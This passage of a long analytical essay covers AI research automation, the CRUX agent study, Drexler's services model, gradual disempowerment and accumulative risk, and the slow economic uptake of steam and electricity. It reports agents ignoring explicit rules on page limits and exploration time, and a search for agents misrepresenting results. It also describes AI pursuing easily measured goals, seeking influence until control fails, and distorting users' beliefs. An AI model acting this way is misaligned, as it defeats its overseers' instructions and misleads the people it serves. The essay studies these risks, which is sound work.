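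It is less clear how far the trend applies to ordinary work. METR designs its tasks to be self-contained so that an outsider can do them and a computer can score them, while professionals rely on context that a new hire would lack. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares forecasts with internal OpenAI and Google data on the research tasks that AI completes at those companies. At an 80% success rate, extrapolations from METR's chart gave task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI observed and 41 times longer than Google observed. The task lengths in *AI 2027* were more than 100 times longer than either company observed. Some gap is expected because the companies' tasks are messier than METR's, but AI must do those messier tasks to automate AI research.

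### Famous proofs and rejected papers

Mathematics provides the strongest evidence that AI can do original work rather than only recombine what people have already done. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. Other people confirmed it within a day using Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. A month earlier, OpenAI had released an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, a central problem in the theory of computation. Scott Aaronson reported in *The Mathocalypse* that Dana Moshkovitz, who had worked on the conjecture for years, said the proof contains a completely new construction.

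In both cases, though, people had already defined success and a computer could recognise it, so failed attempts did little harm. Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI* reports that OpenAI gave an unreleased model about 4,000 problems and posted solutions or progress on 372 of them. A success rate of about 9% is excellent if a checker can help separate the good proofs from the bad. In AI research, a bad idea may use up weeks of computing time before anyone knows it is bad.

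Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested agents on work without such a checker, as part of an evaluation project called CRUX. They took the central questions of two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One concerned the personas that language models adopt, and the other concerned how to detect when a model's input data has shifted from what the model was built for. Agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, \$3,000 of model use and additional computing power to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers, giving them a 2 and a 1 on a scale of 1 to 6.

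The agents handled the engineering well. They ran hundreds of experiments and repaired broken machines, though nine of the eleven collaborators who answered that question beforehand had expected them to get stuck in errors. Their first hypotheses also resembled the human authors' own. But they then abandoned good ideas after tests too small to be conclusive. One agent planned 42 hours of exploration but committed to an approach after five. When AI reviewers criticised a draft, the agents added caveats and kept the flawed design. Both agents left more than half of their budget for model use unspent. Another run on one of the questions, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, failed in much the same ways.

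The study covered only two papers, which is a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written what they were grading, and they had their own answers to the same questions. Kapoor and Narayanan, who helped to run the study, are also the best-known defenders of the slow view. Stronger models have appeared since the study came out in August, but newer evidence supports the same conclusion. METR's November tests included tasks that call for judgement, and Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee.

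The CRUX logs also provide one piece of evidence on Christiano's worry. Kirgis and colleagues looked for agents hiding or misrepresenting results to make their papers more convincing, and found no significant cases. More often, the agents gave up attractive claims when the data went against them. This is mildly reassuring about those models when they recognized they were being tested, but it is little evidence about stronger models with a greater incentive to mislead.

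AI already contributes a great deal where a computer can score the result, but much less where somebody has to judge whether a question or an answer is worth pursuing. Kapoor and colleagues think this gap is growing. Whether it will stop recursive self-improvement depends on how much of AI research consists of such judgement, and Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know. If a tenth of the work had to stay at human speed, research as a whole could never go more than ten times faster, however good AI became at the rest. The fiftyfold speed-up in *AI 2027* requires the share done at human speed to fall to 2% or less.

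The gap could also close. In the CRUX runs, AI reviewers noticed many of the faults that the human experts later found, although they buried the serious ones among minor complaints. If AI could reliably tell good research from bad, developers could use its verdicts to train better researchers, much as they use proof checkers in mathematics. Kirgis and colleagues can't say whether AI can do this, because both papers were bad, so a reviewer that rejected everything would have looked just as accurate.

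### Drexler's objection: services instead of one system

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, argued that general intelligence need not arrive in a single machine. In his account, companies automate research and development one task at a time, producing a growing collection of services that each do a limited job and then stop. These services include developing new services. Together they could eventually do everything people can do and more, without anyone building an agent that pursues long-term goals of its own. Drexler called this "comprehensive AI services".

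Drexler's account allows for very fast progress, since automating research would still speed it up. It is mainly an objection to the third step of the threshold argument, because there would be no single system to lose control of and people could inspect what passes from one service to another.

The usual reply is that a firm that keeps people at every handoff between AI services will lose to competitors that don't. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the writer Gwern Branwen argued that an AI that acts on its own will outcompete one that waits for a person to approve each step, because waiting costs time and money. Branwen also expected agents to become more intelligent, since they can choose what to learn from and what to compute.

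The AI systems of 2026 support each side on different points. The leading products are general-purpose models that can work as agents, which is closer to what Branwen expected. But companies often run these models in the way Drexler described. OpenAI used about 10,000 agents for 88 hours on the Navier–Stokes problem, and the CRUX agents passed drafts to a separate copy of the model that was given only the finished paper and a review form. The acceleration at Anthropic also looks more like Drexler's account than like a machine rewriting itself, because it comes from people and AI working faster across a whole organisation.

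These services are less separate than the ones Drexler had in mind. When one model runs thousands of them, unwanted behavior from its training can appear in all of them at once, including those meant to check the others. Often only instructions keep each copy to its job. In the CRUX runs, the agents ignored explicit rules about page limits, reviews and how long to explore, so instructions alone seem a weak way to keep a service within its bounds.

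## The view that accumulated effects can be catastrophic on their own

AI might cause a catastrophe without any single system escaping human control. Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, argues that ordinary harms from many systems could weaken a society until it collapses under a shock it would once have survived. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their economies and governments because those institutions no longer need them. In both accounts, the danger comes from AI in use and may arrive gradually. But the arguments require very different kinds of AI, and only Kasirzadeh's clearly applies to AI short of general intelligence.

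### Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis

Researchers often treat existential risks from AI as separate from social harms such as deepfakes, surveillance and job losses. Kasirzadeh thinks such harms can add up to an existential risk.

In Kasirzadeh's account, the process starts with local disruptions, such as a bug in one AI model that causes failures in the systems relying on it. The harm then spreads through the links between economic, political and military systems. For example, a government that uses AI to watch its citizens may meet resistance and respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions. Each harm also makes society less resilient, until a modest shock sets off failures in one system after another and society can't recover. She compares this to climate change, in which emissions that each seem minor have a large combined effect.

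She contrasts this accumulative risk with decisive risk, which comes from a single superintelligent system. Such a system could reach almost everything at once, and each resource it gained would make it harder to stop, so catastrophe would come quickly. Accumulative risk has many sources, most of them unremarkable. The harm spreads only to the systems connected to each source and builds up slowly, with temporary recoveries, though the final collapse could still be fast.

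Kasirzadeh sets her worked example in 2040. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth. Fake images and personalised propaganda have made rational public debate nearly impossible. Surveillance is everywhere, and rival blocs led by the United States and China have split the world economy. Then an AI-driven cyberattack hits power grids on three continents. Markets crash, and distrust built up over years hampers attempts to restore order. Governments are too busy at home to cooperate, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

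The example illustrates the hypothesis poorly. An attack that blacked out much of three continents would be a disaster even for a healthy society, so it is hard to tell how much the earlier harms contribute to the collapse. A better example would be a society that collapses after a shock that societies have often absorbed, such as an ordinary recession, because AI had already weakened it. Kasirzadeh presents the scenario as a thought experiment and attaches no probability to it. She says there is no inherent reason to think the accumulative hypothesis less plausible than the decisive one, but this does not show that it is likely.

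### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues start by asking why institutions serve people at all. Voting and consumer choice are the obvious reasons, but they think it may matter more that economies and states have never been able to function without people.

In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to labour, and consumer spending makes up about 70%. Firms therefore need people as workers and customers. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. Even a dictator needs police officers, who can refuse an order. According to Kulveit and colleagues, states invested in schools and extended political rights partly because they needed skilled workers and motivated armies. They make a similar argument about culture. An ideology that ruined its followers used to die out with them, but one that AI systems produce and spread could outlast the people it harmed.

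If AI does the work, these pressures weaken, even if no AI seeks power or disobeys anyone. Companies that insist on close human oversight lose out to competitors, as Branwen also argued. Wages stop being most people's main source of income, and governments come to rely on taxing AI profits. Kulveit and colleagues compare such governments to rentier states, which live on income from oil or similar sources and can therefore be less attentive to their citizens. Automated security forces might also predict and prevent protests.

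People might stay rich and still lose their say in how society runs, which Kulveit and colleagues call relative disempowerment. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet basic needs, perhaps because AI-run businesses outbid them for land and energy. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) uses the comparison with rentier states to support the prospect of absolute disempowerment, claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is not true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where the state spends heavily on citizens but gives them little political power, so oil states are better evidence for relative disempowerment than for absolute.

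Kulveit and colleagues argue that relying on governments to protect people from what happens in the economy can simply move the problem from the economy to the state. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, citizens come to depend on the state just as it stops needing them.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes by a partly sympathetic critic, accepts that most people could lose influence in this way but doubts that everyone would. Wages might disappear, but some people would still own companies and machines, so the income would go to them. The leaders of a few powerful states and AI companies could ask truthful AI advisers whether they were about to lose control, and would have strong reason to prevent it. The critic guesses that if AI reliably does what its owners intend, all humans losing power is about ten times less likely than extreme concentration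 of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Kulveit and colleagues say little about how such a small group would lose control, so this is a serious objection to the claim that all of humanity would be disempowered. But if a few thousand owners and officials kept their power, billions of people would still have lost theirs. The critic agrees that competition could produce this result without anyone deliberately seizing power.

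### Getting what is easy to measure

Paul Christiano described a similar decline in 2019, in the first half of *What failure looks like*. Trial and error works well when success is easy to measure. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and see which ones work. It is much harder to help Bob decide whether Alice would help create the society he wants, because there is no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Christiano expects machine learning to widen this gap by improving persuasion much faster than real help.

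If the same thing happens throughout society, police forces will suppress complaints instead of preventing crime, and companies will increasingly profit by manipulating customers and regulators. For a while people will notice and choose better measures. Later the systems will become too complicated for people to correct without AI, which will be pursuing something easy to measure. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper". People might get richer for much of this time, and there might never be a moment when everyone agrees that something has gone wrong.

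In Kulveit and colleagues' account, people lose control because institutions no longer need them. In Christiano's, they lose it because institutions become too good at pursuing the wrong targets. The two problems could make each other worse. A police force that relies on witnesses has some reason to reduce actual crime, while a fully automated force could concentrate on its statistics. (In the second half of the essay, some AI systems seek influence for themselves and control fails suddenly, which is closer to the decisive view.)

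### How capable the AI has to be

Kasirzadeh's hypothesis requires the least AI capability. The first disruptions can come from many types of system, and she says her core argument also covers narrower systems with extreme, uncontrollable abilities in particular domains. Her 2040 example requires more, because AI that has eliminated 40% of jobs and handles its own maintenance and even creative development is far beyond a specialised system. But deepfakes, surveillance and automated trading don't require such AI, so a version of the scenario without mass unemployment could involve AI at roughly present levels.

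Gradual disempowerment requires AI that outcompetes people at nearly all cognitive work. Kulveit and colleagues emphasise that earlier machines automated narrow tasks, such as weaving and arithmetic, so people could move into other jobs. If AI did only that, workers would keep much of their bargaining power. An AI that could replace nearly all of them would be AGI by most definitions, including OpenAI's. In *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, Mowshowitz, who takes the danger very seriously, also places it in the period when AI becomes AGI and then superintelligence. The theory therefore explains how a catastrophe could happen gradually, without explaining how narrow AI could cause one.

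Part of the process could start before general intelligence arrives. Surveillance software and armed drones can be specialised systems, and a government with enough of them would need fewer loyal police officers and soldiers. It would still need workers to pay taxes, though, so citizens would keep some influence.

Christiano's argument is harder to classify. *Critiquing "What failure looks like"* interprets it as a claim about "special-purpose AI", and software that maximises clicks or sales already pursues easily measured goals. In his account, however, people lose control only once AI reasoning is much stronger than their own. If he is right, the early stages should be visible before AGI, and studies of feeds, surveillance and pricing can help show whether they are.

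Some later work merges these arguments. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks (2025)* describes gradual loss of control in Kasirzadeh's terms, as smaller disruptions that weaken resilience until a critical event. But the pathway it maps, in which AI displaces workers until people can't afford to survive, comes from gradual disempowerment. *AI Safety Should Prioritize the Future of Work (2025)* makes a more modest connection, applying Kasirzadeh's hypothesis to declining shared prosperity, impaired learning and unequal access to AI, any of which could happen while most people still had jobs.

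### Whether the damage would be permanent

Kasirzadeh considers the objection that the collapse of a civilisation is not the end of humanity, since people have survived many such collapses. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected than any earlier one, so a crisis in one region can quickly become global, as COVID-19 did.

This explains why a collapse might reach everywhere, but not why it would last, as it would have to in order to count as existential. The pandemic disrupted economies around the world, and most of them then recovered. Kasirzadeh doesn't say what would stop the survivors of a collapse from rebuilding. She also mentions a weaker version of her claim, in which accumulated harms cause a catastrophe that is not existential. That version doesn't require the damage to last, and would still give governments plenty of reason to act.

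There is a better explanation of why gradual disempowerment would be permanent. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity? (2026)* counts surviving people as permanently disempowered if they have lost meaningful influence and have no realistic means of ever restoring it. People have been able to restore their influence through strikes and revolutions because rulers needed workers and soldiers. If AI replaced those workers and soldiers, strikes and revolutions would no longer work. Christiano made a related point in a 2021 interview with the podcast AXRP, saying that a collective system much more powerful than humans could stop them from rolling back the changes that created it.

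These explanations depend on AI far more capable than a specialised system. Kasirzadeh's argument therefore fits narrow AI best, but it gives the least reason to expect the damage to be permanent.

### Whether societies recover between shocks

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for describing only feedback that makes matters worse, when societies also repair themselves. People have repeatedly organised against technologies that threatened them, from the Luddites, who broke textile machinery in 1811 and 1812, to the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Jedlička also expects countries to diverge, because the European Union, China and the United States regulate AI very differently. Fear of future AI could even provoke a political upheaval that changes how AI develops before the feared technology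 exists.

Whether repair is enough depends on how fast it is compared with the harm. Suppose a society starts with a strength of 100 and collapses if its strength falls below 20. Each harm removes 10 points, and the society can repair 4 points a year, up to a maximum of 100. The table shows what happens if harms keep arriving for ten years and a severe shock then removes 40 points.

| Time between harms | Strength after ten years | Strength after the severe shock |
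|---|---:|---:|
| Five years | 100 | 60 |
| Two years | 90 | 50 |
| One year | 40 | 0 (collapse) |

Damage builds up if harms arrive more often than once every two and a half years, even though no single harm is serious and repair never stops. If they arrive less often, any number of them will do no lasting damage. Without the earlier harms, the society would easily survive the severe shock.

Kasirzadeh also assumes that harm reduces the ability to repair. If the society repaired 4% of its current strength each year instead of a fixed 4 points, a harm every two years would make it collapse after about 30 years rather than about 72, even without a severe shock. But people can also learn from harm. If experience raised repair to a steady 5 points a year, harms every two years would do no lasting damage.

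These numbers are only illustrative, but they show what the disagreement is about. *Frequent disturbances enhanced the resilience of past human populations* (Riris, Silva and colleagues, 2024) gives some historical support to the idea that societies learn. It is unclear how far this applies to AI. After a bad harvest, people can still agree that it was bad, whereas propaganda and surveillance can damage the trust and information that people need to organise a response. Jedlička also warns of survivorship bias, because having usually escaped technological traps so far doesn't guarantee that societies will escape the next one.

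Resistance does not always repair the damage, either. In Kasirzadeh's account, citizens resist surveillance and the government responds with more of it. Kulveit and colleagues expect automated security forces to make revolt increasingly difficult. Jedlička acknowledges that the Luddites' direct impact was often short-lived and that conflict over AI could become violent. A violent backlash would be another shock.

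People also have to notice a harm before they can resist it. *Memetic Capture (2026)* argues that they can recognise economic and political losses, but may never recognise cultural ones, because culture shapes the values they would use to judge the change. A population whose tastes and ambitions had shifted under AI's influence might feel that it was getting what it wanted. That possibility is a good reason not to rely on protest to reveal cultural harm, but it also makes the claim very hard to test, because people would be equally quiet if the change were harmless.

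### Whether anyone could measure the build-up

Kasirzadeh also considers the objection that her model is too complex to use, because nobody could track how so many small disruptions interact. She replies that the complexity is an advantage. In her view, the familiar thought experiment about a superintelligence that turns everything into paperclips is simple because it leaves out how AI interacts with real societies. People can use a model that includes those interactions to work out what to monitor. She proposes looking for early signs of instability and using computer simulations to refine the hypothesis.

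Kasirzadeh leaves open how anyone would recognise a critical threshold, which could make even a realistic model impossible to use. Until someone specifies a threshold, a society that seems stable could be healthy or close to collapse, and the hypothesis makes no testable prediction.

Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, explain why good evidence of accumulated harm is hard to get. Anyone can copy and inspect a dangerous answer from a chatbot, but a gradual loss of independent judgement leaves no such record. If someone becomes more isolated while using a chatbot, that use may be a cause of the isolation, a response to it, or both. Averages can also hide a small group of people who are doing badly. Li and colleagues don't assume heavy use is harmful, and they cite studies in which AI companions temporarily reduced loneliness. Their main complaint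 is that developers can't show that sustained use is safe by checking answers one at a time.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) made the first large-scale attempt to measure how often conversations with an AI risk harming users by distorting their beliefs, making moral judgements for them, or taking over personal decisions. They analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude. A severe risk of distorted beliefs, the most common severe problem, appeared in fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but that is still up to 100,000 cases in every hundred million. Some users sent personal messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me".

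Moderate and severe cases became more common in user feedback between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't know why, and the kinds of people who give feedback may have changed. Users also rated these conversations higher than average. A company that trains its models to please users could therefore make the problem worse while its satisfaction scores improved, much as Christiano feared.

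Sharma and colleagues expect such cases to compound when they happen repeatedly. Privacy restrictions limited them to studying single conversations, though, so they could estimate how often potentially harmful exchanges occur but not how well people recover from them.

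## How steam and electricity changed production, and why it took decades

People who expect AI to transform society slowly usually cite steam and electricity. Both took decades to raise productivity substantially, but for partly different reasons, only some of which could also slow AI.

### Steam's late contribution

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769. In *Steam as a General Purpose Technology* (2004), the economic historian Nicholas Crafts estimated steam's later contribution to growth in British output per worker. He used growth accounting, which splits growth into the part that comes from giving workers more equipment and the part that economists call total factor productivity, which comes from using labour and equipment more efficiently.

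Between 1870 and 1910, horsepower per worker from factory and mine steam engines grew by 3.9% a year, and income from these engines was about 2.2% of national income. Multiplying the two gives a contribution of about 0.09% a year from extra equipment. The yearly cost of one horsepower, in constant prices, also fell from £7.9 to £4.0. With nearly 9.7 million horsepower in use, this saved about 1.8% of GDP, or 0.05% a year spread over forty years. Engines therefore added about 0.14% a year in all. The table gives Crafts's results for each use of steam, in percentage points a year.

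| Period | Factory and mine engines | Railways | Steamships | All steam |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

At these rates, steam raised output per worker by a total of about 1% in the seventy years before 1830 and about 28% in the eighty years after.

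Steam spread slowly mainly because early engines cost too much to run. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to supply one horsepower for an hour, much less than the 30 pounds earlier engines needed. But water wheels were still cheaper for many purposes, and steam did not supply as much power as water in Britain until 1830. By the middle of the century, engineers had learned to build boilers that could withstand higher pressure, and high-pressure engines cut coal use to 5 pounds. Until then, steam was impractical for long cargo voyages because the coal took up too much cargo space.

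So steam's eighty-year delay supports the slow view of AI less than it seems to. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that people and institutions take a long time to reorganise around a capable technology, but British mill owners were mostly waiting for a better engine. Someone who expects AI itself to improve quickly can therefore accept Crafts's table.

Railways spread much faster than other uses of steam. The Liverpool and Manchester line opened in 1830, and by 1855 the capital invested in British railways equalled 30% of GDP. This may be partly because a railway company could build its system from scratch rather than fit it into an existing factory.

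Crafts's method leaves out what other industries gained by reorganising around steam. Including those gains would probably raise the peak without making it earlier. The historian Nick von Tunzelmann found that inventors had developed all the major advances in textile machinery for other sources of power, so steam did little to bring them about. After 1860 the Corliss engine, a steadier and more efficient steam engine, may have helped manufacturers build larger factories and cluster in cities.

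Even at its peak, steam added less than half a percentage point a year to British growth, and Crafts concludes that it cannot be the main explanation for that growth in the nineteenth century. The industrial revolution, the standard example of the largest kind of transformation, came from many inventions, so AI could match steam's contribution and still fall well short of a transformation on that scale.

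### From one engine to a motor on every machine

Electricity is a better test of whether reorganisation causes delay, because factories had electric motors for decades before they got most of the benefit. In *An Historical Perspective on the Value of Electricity in American Manufacturing*, the energy analyst Warren Devine reconstructed the change from engineering journals of the time.

In most American factories of the 1880s, a single steam engine or water wheel drove all the machines. It turned iron or steel "line shafts" that ran along the ceiling of each floor. Leather belts connected these to shorter shafts, and those to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even when the work called for a different order. The belts between floors ran through holes that let fire spread. Every shaft turned from morning until night, even if only one machine was in use,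 and friction in the shafting took between a third and three-quarters of the power. When a line shaft broke, work stopped in the whole room.

Manufacturers began using electric motors to drive machinery in about 1883. At first they put a large motor where the steam engine had been and kept the shafts and belts, so nothing changed on the factory floor. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, for example, one motor drove 1,200 looms. The change saved money for small firms, whose small steam engines had wasted coal, and for mills that could bring in cheap water power from a distance.

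In the 1890s some manufacturers adopted "group drive", in which each group of machines had its own motor and a short shaft. General Electric's works in Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. A department could work late without running the rest of the plant. Architects also had more freedom. In 1897 the Keating Wheel Company built a factory with six wings at right angles to the main building, a layout that would have been very awkward to power with belts from one engine.

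The last step was "unit drive", which gave each machine its own motor and eliminated the shafts. Most engineers in the 1890s thought this was extravagant for all but the largest machines. Machines in a group rarely need full power at the same moment, so they can share a fairly small motor. With unit drive, each motor had to be large enough for its own machine's heaviest work, so a factory might have to buy five to seven times as much motor capacity.

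### Where the gains came from

Unit drive saved energy, but the savings were small relative to total manufacturing costs. The US Government Printing Office found that its presses used 12% less electricity per impression with individual motors than when driven as a group of thirteen, and over 40% less when only five of the thirteen were running. Energy made up only about 0.5% to 3% of the cost of manufactured goods, so even a 40% saving would have cut total costs by little more than 1%. Meanwhile, output in the Printing Office's pressroom rose by 15%. The superintendent of the Baldwin Locomotive Works said he would have installed electric drive even if it had needed several times as much power as shafts and belts.

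Without shafts, manufacturers could arrange machines in the order of the work, so that materials travelled less. They could move one machine without stopping the others, and add a new department without rehanging shafts. Overhead cranes could reach any part of the floor. Light was better, and belts no longer threw greasy dust around the room. Machines ran at steadier speeds because there were fewer belts to slip, which improved both the quality and quantity of the work. *General Purpose Technologies and Productivity Surges* (David and Wright, 2003) adds that factories could now be single-storey buildings with lighter walls, because the structure no longer had to support heavy shafting.

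In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that output often rose by 20% or 30%, sometimes more, with the same floor space, machinery and workers. Much of this evidence comes from engineers and satisfied owners speaking at technical meetings, and some comes from people who sold the equipment. Owners whose factories gained little from converting probably had less reason to report it.

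### How quickly motors spread

The economist Paul David used electrification to explain how computers could be common while productivity grew slowly (*Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, 2000). Electric motors supplied roughly 5% of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and about half in 1919.

Successful technologies often spread along an S-shaped logistic curve. The odds (the share that has switched divided by the share that hasn't) grow by the same percentage every year, so the logarithm of the odds rises in a straight line. Going from a share of 5% (log-odds of −2.94) to 50% (log-odds of 0) in twenty years means a rise of 0.147 a year. Ten more years at that pace brings the log-odds to 1.47 in 1929, a share of 81%. The actual share, from Devine's figures, was 78%.

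| Year | Actual share of electric motors | Curve through 5% in 1899 and 50% in 1919 | Curve through the actual shares in 1889 and 1899 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 1889 | 0.3% | 1.2% | 0.3% |
| 1899 | 4.8% | 5.0% | 4.8% |
| 1909 | 24.7% | 18.7% | 48.3% |
| 1919 | 53.1% | 50.0% | 94.5% |
| 1929 | 78.4% | 81.3% | 99.7% |
| 1939 | 86.1% | 95.0% | nearly 100% |

The curve's close match for 1929 is partly luck. If it starts from the unrounded shares of 4.8% and 53.1%, it gives 84% for that year. Both versions of the curve are well above the actual share in 1939.

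The last column, which is more useful to forecasters, shows what someone would have predicted in 1899 by fitting the same kind of curve to the previous ten years. They would have expected motors to take over almost completely by 1919, but motors had reached only about half by then. The early adopters included printers and textile mills, which had the most to gain from clean and steady power, and the pace slowed as motors spread to other industries. Forecasts that extrapolate from the first users of AI could likewise overestimate how fast it will spread.

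These shares also overstate how far factories had reorganised, because a motor that turned the old line shafts counts as much as one attached to a lathe. Nobody collected figures on unit drive, but Devine infers that it became usual only after the First World War, based on engineering debates, machine designs and the shrinking size of the average motor. In 1926 a General Electric engineer still recommended group drive for many purposes, and a shoe factory in Maine used electric motors to turn line shafts until 1962.

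David points out that a cost-saving technology adds most to productivity growth slightly after half of factories have adopted it. Growth in any year depends on how many factories switch that year. On a logistic curve, only about a fifth as many switch each year when 5% have adopted the technology as when 50% have. The peak comes slightly after the halfway point because average costs have fallen by then, so each further saving is larger relative to those costs. National statistics can therefore show almost no gain for years, even while every firm that adopts the technology benefits.

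### The surge of the 1920s

Total factor productivity in American manufacturing grew by less than 1% a year for about thirty years, then by more than 5% a year between 1919 and 1929. David and Wright found that growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main groups of industries. The exception was transport equipment, where productivity had already grown unusually fast in the previous decade. Such a broad improvement suggests a common cause rather than a series of unrelated inventions. The capital needed per unit of output also fell in 15 of 17 industry groups, after rising in most of them for decades. The improvement tended to be larger in industries that had electrified further.

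Electric drive alone can't account for a surge of this size. If every American factory had switched to unit drive during the 1920s and gained 30%, the upper end of Crocker's usual range, productivity would have risen by 30% over the decade. It actually rose by about 70%, even though many factories had switched earlier or did not switch at all. Electricity might have contributed more if factories designed around it from the start gained more than the ones Crocker knew in 1901.

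David and Wright's own explanation combines electrification with a change in the labour market. More than a million Europeans a year had emigrated to the United States in the decade before 1914. The war interrupted this, and Congress restricted immigration in 1921 and 1924. Industrial wages after 1920 were 50% to 70% higher, relative to prices, than they had been ten years earlier. Employers hired more selectively, and workers changed jobs less often. David and Wright think this made electrification more productive, since a breakdown in a fast-moving electric plant was expensive and experienced workers helped prevent it. Ford's assembly line, which its engineers openly explained to other manufacturers, was spreading at the same time.

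The statistics can't separate these causes cleanly. David links the surge to growth in "secondary motors", which he treats as a measure of unit drive. Devine's tables use the same term for motors that ran on electricity the factory generated itself, and Devine thinks those more often drove groups of machines. The engineers' descriptions of what unit drive did inside a factory are better evidence than the correlation across industries.

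### How long the delay really was

Crafts counts about forty years from the first commercial power stations, which opened in the early 1880s, to electricity's main effect on American growth. But the length of the delay depends on when one considers the technology ready. David says the main technical components of a universal electricity supply were in place only around 1902 or 1903, and counting from then halves the delay. If one counts from when power from regional utilities became cheap, between 1914 and 1917, the delay is only a few years. The longer counts include time that engineers spent improving the technology, so they are a poor measure of how slowly factories adapted to it.

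David and Wright suggest that war also delayed the American adoption of unit drive through its effects on industrial investment, and that this delay left more room for rapid growth in the 1920s.

Other countries caught up faster. Britain built most of its national grid between 1929 and 1933, and by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. Japan relied on borrowed technology, yet by 1930 its shift to electric power was more complete than America's. Total factor productivity in Japanese manufacturing grew 4.3% a year in the 1920s, up from 2.2% in the previous twelve years. Many Japanese workshops had never used steam, so they went straight from hand tools to machines with small motors. Small match factories survived competition from two large companies this way. According to *How They Won the Market*, ETHW's history of the electric motor, early promoters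 in the West had hoped motors would revive small workshops.

These cases suggest that much of the American delay was the time pioneers needed to find out what worked, which later adopters could skip. But copying the technology did not guarantee the same results. British manufacturing productivity grew by 1.9% a year between 1924 and 1937, about three times its rate before 1914 but much slower than American growth in the 1920s.

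### Which causes of delay could apply to AI

David and Wright think the largest obstacle to electrification before the 1920s was that old factories still worked. Suppose an old factory, already paid for, costs \$100 a day to run. A new electric one costs \$85 a day to run, plus \$25 a day to pay off the building and machines. The owner does better to keep the old factory, even though somebody building from scratch would choose the electric one. Electrification therefore had to wait for old factories to wear out or for a boom in new building, which came in the 1920s. This obstacle should be weaker for AI in office work, because a firm can subscribe to a model without replacing its buildings or machines. It could still matter where AI has to work with expensive machinery, or with old software that a hospital or bank can't easily replace.

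In real terms, the price of electricity fell by only 1.3% a year between 1892 and 1902, then by 6.8% a year over the next decade and 10% a year from 1912 to 1920. The fall accelerated partly because electricity companies largely escaped regulation by town governments and could build networks across whole regions. AI reaches most users over an internet that already exists, though the supply of chips and power could keep it expensive for some uses. The economist Jack Triplett objected to David's comparison, arguing that computing had become cheaper much faster than electricity did. David disputed the figures and replied that the pace had never depended on price alone, because factories had to change so much else.

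Many manufacturers didn't know how to use electric motors well, so installing them did not automatically raise output. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and providing the engineering work free. AI companies can similarly send engineers to their customers. People who expect a fast transition argue that AI will also become good at setting itself up. If it does, a shortage of skills will delay AI much less than it delayed electric motors.

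One reason electrification took decades was that engineers had to learn how to design factories and machines around individual motors. In 1891 the engineer H. C. Spaulding described a printing house with a motor on every press and no shafts, but others took more than thirty years to work out the details across industry. Machine tools were part of the problem because their makers had designed them for belts. In 1904 several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their models to individual motors, and a 1928 textbook still described building the motor into the machine as a trend. Manufacturers also had to stop thinking of electricity as a substitute for the steam engine before they could see what else it made possible.

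This last cause seems the most likely to apply to AI. A company that gives its staff a chatbot without changing its procedures resembles the mill in Taftville. Finding a better way to organise the work probably takes trial and error in real companies, and AI could suggest arrangements much faster than companies could try them. Once found, though, a good arrangement might spread quickly, as unit drive did in Japan, especially if AI companies have as much reason to teach it as Detroit Edison had.

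David warned against using the history of the dynamo to predict the timetable of a new technology, because the path depends on private decisions and public policies that nobody has made yet. AI could also differ from the electric motor by making research itself more productive. Crafts (2021), in *Artificial Intelligence as a general-purpose technology*, argues that the essence of the industrial revolution was a new method of invention, which brought little productivity growth at first but faster technological progress in the long run. If AI does the same, slow growth in the early years would not be evidence that its eventual effect will be small.

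## Computing, complementary investment and whether lags are shrinking

Computers spread when governments already published detailed productivity figures, so economists could watch the delay as it happened. American productivity grew slowly for about two decades while firms bought more and more computers. It accelerated for roughly ten years from 1995, then slowed again.

### Solow's remark and the boom that followed

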